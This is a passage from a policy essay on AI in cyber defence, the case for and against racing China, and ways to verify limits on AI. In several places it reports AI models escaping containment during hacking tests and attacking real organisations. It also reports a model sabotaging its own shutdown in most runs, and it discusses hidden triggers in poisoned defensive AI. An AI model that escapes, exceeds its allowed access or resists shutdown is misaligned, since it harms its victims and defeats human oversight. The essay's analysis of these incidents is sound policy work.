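NATO and the EU have completed only small parts of the first step. In 2022 the EU extended its list of critical sectors in the NIS2 directive. It uses the list to determine which organisations have to meet security standards. Taddeo and Floridi had suggested turning it into a list of places that states may not attack, but the EU has not done so. Its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

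NATO has deliberately kept its threshold vague. In 2021 its leaders agreed that a series of cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, which could trigger the alliance's promise of collective defence, but said they would decide case by case. The usual argument for vagueness is that an opponent who knows the exact threshold can attack just below it.

Automation weakens that argument. A conventional program can act only on explicit rules, so a government that lets such a program counterattack has already drawn a red line in its code. If the government keeps that line secret, an opponent may cross it by mistake. A language model could follow a vaguer instruction, but then the government could not be sure when it would strike.

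Proportionality is harder to define than a list of targets. Taddeo acknowledges that cyberattacks often do no physical damage, which makes their harm difficult to measure. If an attack locks a hospital's records for a day, a proportionate response might be to disable one server, or it might be to shut down a ministry's network for a day. In their 2018 article, Taddeo and Floridi offer no way to choose between such responses and leave the question to governments.

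Clearly marking targets as forbidden is also not enough by itself. The UN's 2015 norm on critical infrastructure did not prevent the 2026 attacks on water systems. One outside expert quoted by PC Gamer suspected that the attackers were affiliated with Iran. If that is right, the problem was less the lack of a clear prohibition than that the attackers faced too few consequences.

### Tests that strengthen one side

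Joint tests would help the participating countries fight better. Taddeo and Floridi expect the matches to improve the alliance's strategies as well as expose its weaknesses. But NATO countries training their AI systems against one another would look like preparation for war to Russia or China, and in a security dilemma that tends to provoke a response.

Their proposal for sharing weaknesses has the same problem. Rivals often run the same software, so if NATO members disclose a flaw only to each other, they can protect their own networks and still use it to break into everyone else's. Telling the manufacturer would protect all sides once users installed the fix. OpenAI told the manufacturer about the previously unknown flaw that its models had exploited to reach the internet during their escape.

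Testing can reasonably be defended as a way to prevent accidents, and a counterattack that spreads out of control is bad for rivals too. Taddeo notes that Stuxnet also infected computers in Azerbaijan, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and the United States. Allies could keep most of this benefit and alarm others less by testing whether a system stops when told to and stays within its assigned network, and by publishing the results. Testing how well the system breaks into others does more to improve it as a weapon.

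The 2026 incidents showed that the tests themselves can cause attacks, a danger Taddeo and Floridi had not mentioned. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards. Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported a similar disclosure by Anthropic. In August, Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reported that models from both companies had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute. A rule that made sparring compulsory would also need to require strict containment, or it would make accidents more likely.

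Allies practise cyber defence together in Locked Shields, a large annual exercise that NATO's affiliated cyber centre in Estonia has run since 2010, but no ally has to test an AI system there before deploying it. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes joint guidance on AI agents that agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and other countries issued in May 2026. The guidance advises on protecting systems that use agents but does not require any tests.

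Anthropic, a private company, has come closer to the second step than any government. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to firms that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. In June 2026 it added 150 organisations in 15 countries. But Csernatoni and Pawlak also report that an American export-control order then made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, which in effect shut the models off for every customer. European governments could hardly build a shared defence on models that the American government might cut off without warning.

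### Enforcement and the veto

The third step depends on an authority that can rule against powerful states. A Security Council decision to impose sanctions needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. China could have vetoed any penalty for the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to it, and the United States could veto any penalty for its own operations. A dispute over the veto helped to defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946.

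In August 2018, Taddeo considered who should enforce the rules. The authority would have to make states comply, investigate suspected state attacks, and expose and punish violations. Taddeo rejected bodies led by private companies, including one proposed by Microsoft, because they would be too weak to withstand political pressure. Taddeo argued that only the Security Council had the necessary resources and coercive power, and cited Article 26 of the UN Charter as a basis for its role.

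This does not answer the objection. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to UN members. It gives the Council no power to investigate or punish a particular attack, and it leaves the veto in place. Another part of the Charter requires a country to abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but that rule does not cover sanctions. Taddeo expected "problems, mistakes, and even failures" and thought that states should go ahead anyway, but this gives a permanent member no reason to vote against itself.

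Separating investigation from punishment would make more of the third step feasible. A technical body could examine an incident and publish its findings without asking the Council to impose penalties. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, so a permanent member that blocked a case would at least face a public debate. These measures could make denial politically riskier, but they would not force a great power to stop.

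In the meantime, Taddeo and Floridi wanted NATO and the EU to enforce the norms within their own remits. The EU has done some of this. It created a system of sanctions for cyberattacks in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against people and organisations in Russia, China and North Korea, including some it linked to WannaCry and NotPetya. The sanctions came three years after those attacks, and because the EU was judging outsiders on behalf of its own members, they were not the neutral ruling that Taddeo and Floridi had in mind.

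AI companies have since become important sources of evidence about cyberattacks. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers had used its model, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the intrusion at Hugging Face. When attackers run models on their own machines, investigators have much less evidence. Google based its attribution of the fully automated attack on Russian comments in the code, which anyone could have planted, and it did not name a group or state.

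Evidence from companies will not persuade everyone either. Anthropic did not explain in its public report how it had traced the 2025 campaign to the Chinese state, and Beijing has no reason to take an American firm's word for it. An enforcement body would need access to the companies' records and enough independence for both sides to trust its interpretation of them.

### How their position changed

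Taddeo and Floridi soon became more cautious about the technology. In 2019 they and McCutcheon argued in *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* that nobody should trust AI with cybersecurity, by which they meant handing over a task with little or no control over how the system does it. They reasoned that attackers can corrupt the AI itself by slipping false data into its training or hiding a trigger that makes it misbehave only when they choose. In one study they cite, adding 8 per cent of false data to a system that set drug doses changed the doses of half the patients by about 75 per cent. A good record proves little about a system with a hidden trigger, because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

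This makes the third premise of the 2018 article more worrying and the second less useful. An enemy that had corrupted a defensive AI could make it ignore a real attack. If the system were allowed to retaliate, the enemy might also be able to make it strike an innocent country.

Taddeo and colleagues proposed three precautions. Reliable suppliers should build the systems in house, using data they have collected and checked themselves. They should train the systems against other AI systems. They should also run an identical copy of each system under controlled conditions and compare the two continuously, so that any difference raises an alarm. Taddeo and colleagues considered all three essential for national defence, though too expensive for many businesses.

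Taddeo and colleagues kept the sparring idea from 2018 but replaced the Security Council with technical standards and certification. A country can adopt those without waiting for its rivals, which is in tension with the earlier claim that unilateral approaches will be ineffective. Taddeo and colleagues were also more hopeful about defence. They thought that software able to find and repair its own flaws could reduce the attacker's advantage, which Taddeo had treated as a permanent feature of cyberspace a year before.

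Taddeo and Floridi kept to their earlier programme. The 2019 paper still counts the ability to answer an anonymous attack as an advantage of AI, and a 2021 reprint of the Nature article kept the three recommendations. Also in 2021, Taddeo and three other colleagues proposed ethical principles for AI in national defence that require people to remain morally responsible for what a system does and be able to override it. A counterattack could meet that standard only if it left someone time to intervene, which may be difficult at the speed of the 2025 campaign, when Claude was already making several requests a second.

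## The objection that restraint hands victory to the rival

Taddeo and Floridi wanted NATO and the EU to adopt rules for AI in cyber defence without waiting for Russia or China. Many opponents of AI regulation think it is a mistake to adopt rules before a rival does. They argue that the first country to reach a certain level of AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that a rival will either refuse to stop or sign an agreement and cheat. In their view, rules would then hold back only the countries that obeyed them, so a country that can win the race should try to win it.

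### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them.

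He also has a reason to expect treaties to fail. Cold War rivals with thousands of warheads each could gain little by secretly building more. But if a lead of a few months in AI could settle the contest, a country that broke a treaty by secretly restarting its work might win outright, and each side would fear that the other was about to try.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument does not depend on superintelligence. They think China favours AI arms control for two reasons. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They conclude that the United States should deny China the technology and develop its own as quickly as possible, to keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance".

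Some American officials have taken a similar position. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

### What different rules would cost

The objection is much stronger against some rules than others, because rules differ in how much a state gives up by following them and how much it would lose if its rival cheated.

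| Type of rule | Cost of keeping it | Extra loss if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on development, such as a cap on training compute | Slower progress in medicine, industry and weapons | The state's lead, perhaps for good |
| Rule of use, such as human control of nuclear launches | One military option | Some advantage in a crisis |
| Safety test before a model's release | Usually weeks or months for each model | Up to the same weeks or months of its lead |

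Aschenbrenner's fear of a secret restart applies to limits on developing AI. It hardly applies to Taddeo and Floridi's red lines, which limit how AI is used. A country that promised not to attack hospitals could keep building the best AI it can, and would lose little if its rival broke the same promise.

A state may even want to keep some rules whatever its rival does, such as human approval for automated counterattacks.

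### Whether the leader would dominate

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the first premise, that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control of the others. A country with very advanced AI might well defeat one that had only today's models, but it might not defeat one whose AI was a single step behind. If progress is gradual, the leader might need to reach capability level 30 while its rival was still at level 15 to gain that advantage.

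Aschenbrenner's own figures imply that a country would need to be two or three years ahead in AI to have a lead like the coalition's in the Gulf War. If AI produces a century of military progress in a decade, a year's lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress. Edelman's estimates of the current American lead ran from three to 18 months, which would be worth between two and a half and 15 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if AI improved explosively. But a country has to build a new weapon in quantity before it can win a war with it, and the coalition already had its weapons in the field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt on historical grounds that a country could quickly turn AI into military dominance.

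A long lead would also be hard to keep. Followers can train on the leader's outputs or steal its models. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the most capable states. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would be easy and concludes that the labs should lock down their secrets.

Defenders of racing can reply that self-improving AI might let the leader pull away. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but answer that people would also be most likely to lose control of the AI during such rapid progress, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

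They conclude that racing is no longer always a state's best choice, but their illustrative numbers do not quite support this. They value joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 3, a joint race at 1 and being left behind at 0. With these values, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains a point by racing if its rival races. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race therefore makes racing the better choice. Restraint needs a further benefit, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, for example on safety research, would provide one. If that raised the value of joint restraint to 4, a state should hold back as long as it thought its rival less than 50 per cent likely to race.

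### Whether winning would be safe

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the first premise, that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power, but argue that it is a reason not to race. An American project to build such a system would give China a reason to attack before it was finished. If the project succeeded and its makers lost control of the system, the United States would face something stronger than its own armed forces. If they kept control, a handful of people would have enough power to overthrow American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

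Espionage does not offer a way out. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps pace and the American lead disappears. If they cannot, China has more reason to bomb the data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- **China does not understand what is at stake.** But then it is not racing to superintelligence, and the United States has no need to.
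- **China does not know how far the project has got.** This is unlikely, because the project would use huge amounts of electricity and equipment that China could monitor.
- **China thinks it can win.** The race would then be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

A country might still rationally race. In one example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Building is therefore the better choice. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5 per cent would make holding back the better choice, so the case for racing depends on how likely the rival is to stop.

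The risk of war may be lower than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI improving explosively.

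Aschenbrenner argues that a bigger lead would reduce the danger. A country two years ahead could spend six months making its AI safe, but a country two months ahead could not. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted safety rules. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires China to watch its defeat approach without attacking. They also see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety. China would also have reason to refuse the deal because nobody could make the United States keep its promise. Aschenbrenner himself warns that whoever has superintelligence will be strongly tempted to use it to crush opposition.

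Katzke and Futerman's argument does not work against Dodge and Hochberg, who expect a long industrial contest over chips, energy and talent, with no single winning move. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, a permanent limit that only one side kept would still badly hurt that side, but a delay of a few months would not. They recommend maximum speed without explaining how it would keep AI under control, even though they write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own". They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model, when it had no explicit instruction to allow itself to be shut down, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

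### Whether China would keep an agreement

China has repeatedly asked for international rules on AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to write the rules, obtain foreign technology and delay the leader. They compare it with President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953, which spread civilian nuclear technology that in some cases ended up in weapons programmes. The comparison is a good warning about agreements that share technology, but it is less relevant to agreements that only limit it.

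Opponents of restraint also point out that China made its proposal only months before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese spying campaign that had used Claude. The spying broke no promise to limit AI, so it is weak evidence that China would cheat on one. Xi's 2015 pledge to Obama is better evidence, because American officials concluded that China had broken it within about three years.

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would gain from a slowdown supports arguments both for and against an agreement. A country that gains from an agreement has a reason to keep it alive, although it would gain even more by cheating undetected. How far the United States could trust China would therefore depend on how soon it could detect cheating and whether it would respond. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but note that other governments knew about them and lacked the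 will to act.

Their account also gives a reason to think American restraint would slow China. They say DeepSeek almost certainly trained its 2025 model on the outputs of Western models. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows. This effect would weaken as they caught up, since they would then have to make their own discoveries, with far less compute.

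China has its own reasons for distrust. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed engineers in the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. When Anthropic proposed a conditional pause in AI development, an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the proposal as part of a company strategy that also included defence work.

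According to the same analysis, laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under effective verification. Such a conditional rule answers the claim that rules bind only those who keep them, because each side is free to resume if the other does not stop. A side that cheats could still gain ground before anyone notices. If cheating takes four months to detect, the honest side could lose about four months of progress, which would be tolerable in a long industrial contest but possibly fatal in the race Aschenbrenner describes.

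### Keeping the lead through chip controls

The United States has tried harder to hold China back than to restrain itself. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the export controls of October 2022 partly to a fear that China would reach AGI first and use it to gain a strategic advantage. Anthropic strongly supports such controls, and its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits them with helping to protect the democracies' lead in compute. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from the controls even if they did nothing for safety.

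Washington has not followed this advice consistently. In May 2025 it scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted chip exports to much of the world, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". It also decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Such sales might keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which would suit David Sacks's aim of a world that runs on it, but they also give China more compute.

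The controls also fail to block all access to restricted chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. (Claude wrote most of the section of their article containing these examples, and they edited it.) In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed smuggling was taking place, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

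Even so, China is short of chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

The controls also give China a reason to replace American chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial traffic for one of its models, as TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this shows only partial independence. China had already made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the controls of 2022, but the controls probably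 made that goal more urgent and guaranteed Chinese chipmakers more customers.

Export controls therefore seem to slow China now and speed up its independence later. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. Aschenbrenner was less confident. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that chip manufacturing was a small part of a data centre's cost. A determined government could pay the difference. He also noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

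Controls on models can hurt the country that imposes them, as happened in June 2026 when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Dodge and Hochberg criticise the order, which supposedly followed evidence that users could get round the models' safeguards. They argue that no leading language model could meet a standard that requires safeguards users can't get round.

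In October 2026 China published a draft list of 23 AI technologies that companies would need permission to export, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. A country preparing to hide a decisive weapon would probably not allow this much access. But the list would give Beijing a legal way to restrict that access later, and a bargaining chip against American controls.

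### Spending the lead on safety

A country with a lead can use some of it to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories agreed with part of the objection, writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request as preparation for future coordination.

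The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities. A company can evidently pause on its own after a serious enough incident, but pausing before anything has gone wrong is harder to justify to investors.

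On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block dangerous training. Most unusually, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait is meant to stop AI from improving AI faster than people can check the results. Amodei opposes a general pause.

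American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, so the plan directly tests the objection. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and Chinese progress not at all, it would use up all of a three-month lead, half of a six-month lead or a sixth of an 18-month lead. The same loss would recur with each much stronger model, so even an 18-month lead would cover only six waits. In practice, each wait should shorten the lead by less, because human researchers and older models could keep working and Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Whether the United States could follow the plan and stay ahead depends heavily on which estimate of its lead is right. Chip controls could lengthen the lead, which may be the best argument for combining the two policies.

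The gain in safety is harder to measure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A compulsory wait would restore some of that time, but it would achieve little if companies used it to prepare their next training run.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks, who still advises Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge has some force, since a rich company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a small one. But the wait would fall mainly on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Anthropic could be self-interested and still be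 right about the danger, so Congress would do better to ask which companies each rule would burden. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026), which may improve the plan's chances, though Trump could veto it.

According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose, which is roughly what we would expect from a company that cannot bind its rivals if the objection is right.

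## Whether limits on AI can be verified

An agreement to limit AI would protect neither government unless each could catch the other cheating in time to respond. Verification, or checking that the other side is keeping the agreement, is much easier for some limits than for others. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but physically inspecting a drone does not reveal what its software will do.

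### Why states refuse inspectors

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, yet rivals seldom agree to save some of that money by limiting arms. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn where it is weak.

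In their model, one state might build a new weapon and the other watches for it. In each period, building costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. S is what a deal saves the two states together, which they can use to reward compliance. G is how much better off the new weapon would make the cheat than a collapse of the deal would. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, compliance pays if:

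[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because the weapon works and everyone learns of it or because the rival notices the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from building. If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 0.1, the rival needs a 22 per cent chance of noticing. If the cheat can build twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, the rival needs a chance of about 63 per cent.

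Spies and satellites are sometimes enough to monitor an agreement effectively. If they are not, the arming state has to give its rival access, and the more it reveals, the better the rival would do in a war. Past some point, the rival gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if effective monitoring requires the arming state to reveal more than this.

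If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, no matter how quickly a cheat could arm. This partly answers Aschenbrenner's fear that a country could win by secretly restarting its AI work. With perfect monitoring, the honest side would know at once and could respond as if there had never been a deal, but it might still lose ground if it had closed its laboratories and needed months to reopen them.

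### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this interpretation contributed to the 2003 invasion.

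Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could count ships that took years to build in open yards. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so France insisted on inspections, which Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know.

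Verification also constrained arms control during the Cold War. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to check it, and a similar agreement succeeded in 1972. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories.

A government that wants to keep its weapons can always use spying as an excuse, so public complaints about inspectors prove little. Coe and Vaynman have better evidence, including British cabinet papers and captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. It shows that the fear of spying was real, but not that it was the only obstacle, since Stalin wanted a bomb in 1946 regardless of what inspectors might have seen.

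### Technology that armies and businesses share

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why limits on some technologies are harder to verify than limits on others. The difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian versions, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the versions look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals much more than whether a state is complying.

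| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Limits possible with few or restricted inspections: warships, combat aircraft |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Limits possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 technologies, and the only agreement covering one in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

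Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. Their argument is convincing for military software but too broad for AI as a whole. They classified complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Most proposals for limiting AI, however, would control chips. An agreement could also cap all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, so that inspectors would not need to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made land forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but would have had to do without cars and lorries. A cap on the largest training runs would cost the economy less, though still a good deal.

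### Finding data centres

Epoch AI has catalogued 96 AI data centres whose computing equipment can together draw 15.1 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company statements to work out what they contain. Its *Google Omaha*, for example, estimates that one site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI has said that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts and may not know who uses the ones it finds, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

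Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. Sites of that size need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

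The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program sorted satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but say that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tries hard to hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that satellites probably cannot tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

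Whether this is good enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10^27 operations would keep about 20,000 H100s busy for two years. Satellites should be able to find a site that big. At the same rate, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks, so enforcing the lower limits would require finding much smaller sites.

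Parshall proposes to look for those in electricity records. Even 16 H100s use as much power as about 20 American households, and they use it around the clock. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power it supplied with the power its meters recorded, which helped it cut theft by more than 80 per cent. Much of that theft was by cannabis growers. For AI, inspectors would still have to visit suspicious sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace-safety inspections the United States carries out each year.

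The method suits a government policing its own companies. A rival government would need access to the national grid's records, which would also help it plan an attack on the grid. Few governments would hand them over, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give.

### Counting and locating chips

A registry would follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, though Chinese manufacturers would have to take part. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million untraced, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

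A registry records where chips should be, and a location check tests whether they are there. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such checks as highly effective and not invasive, and think governments could introduce them within about a year. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful because current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering. Neither a registry nor a location check can show what a chip is doing.

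Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods to help the United States enforce its export controls. A treaty would need checks on both countries, so American companies would have to let China track their chips too. Enforcing export controls could still be useful practice for verifying a treaty.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, compare serial numbers with a registry and test whether the machines work. They need to be thorough, because people may try to deceive them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to mislead inspectors about equipment that had already gone to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that governments could use inspections now, but that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

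Finding out what the chips are doing requires records of their use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that flows into and out of a cluster of chips, without relying on processors that both sides trust. Inspectors could then rerun some of the work the owner had declared and check whether the results matched. They would learn nothing from these records about clusters the owner had not declared.

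Inspecting AI training can expose code and data that are among a company's most valuable secrets, and possibly military work in the same building. Designers of verification systems therefore try to measure as little as possible. Parshall cites a finding by Kimpson and colleagues that the pattern of a site's power use over time can distinguish training from running a finished model. The INF Treaty similarly let inspectors identify a banned missile without examining the permitted ones.

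A neutral inspectorate could also keep what it learned confidential. Each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it, which would be hard to promise after the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy.

If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre's chips are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a rule that permits some uses and forbids others, but it is far more disruptive for everyone who depends on the data centre.

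### Research, model weights and military software

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a limit on chips, so some proposals would restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. He acknowledges that the main difficulty is detecting research that needs few chips. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

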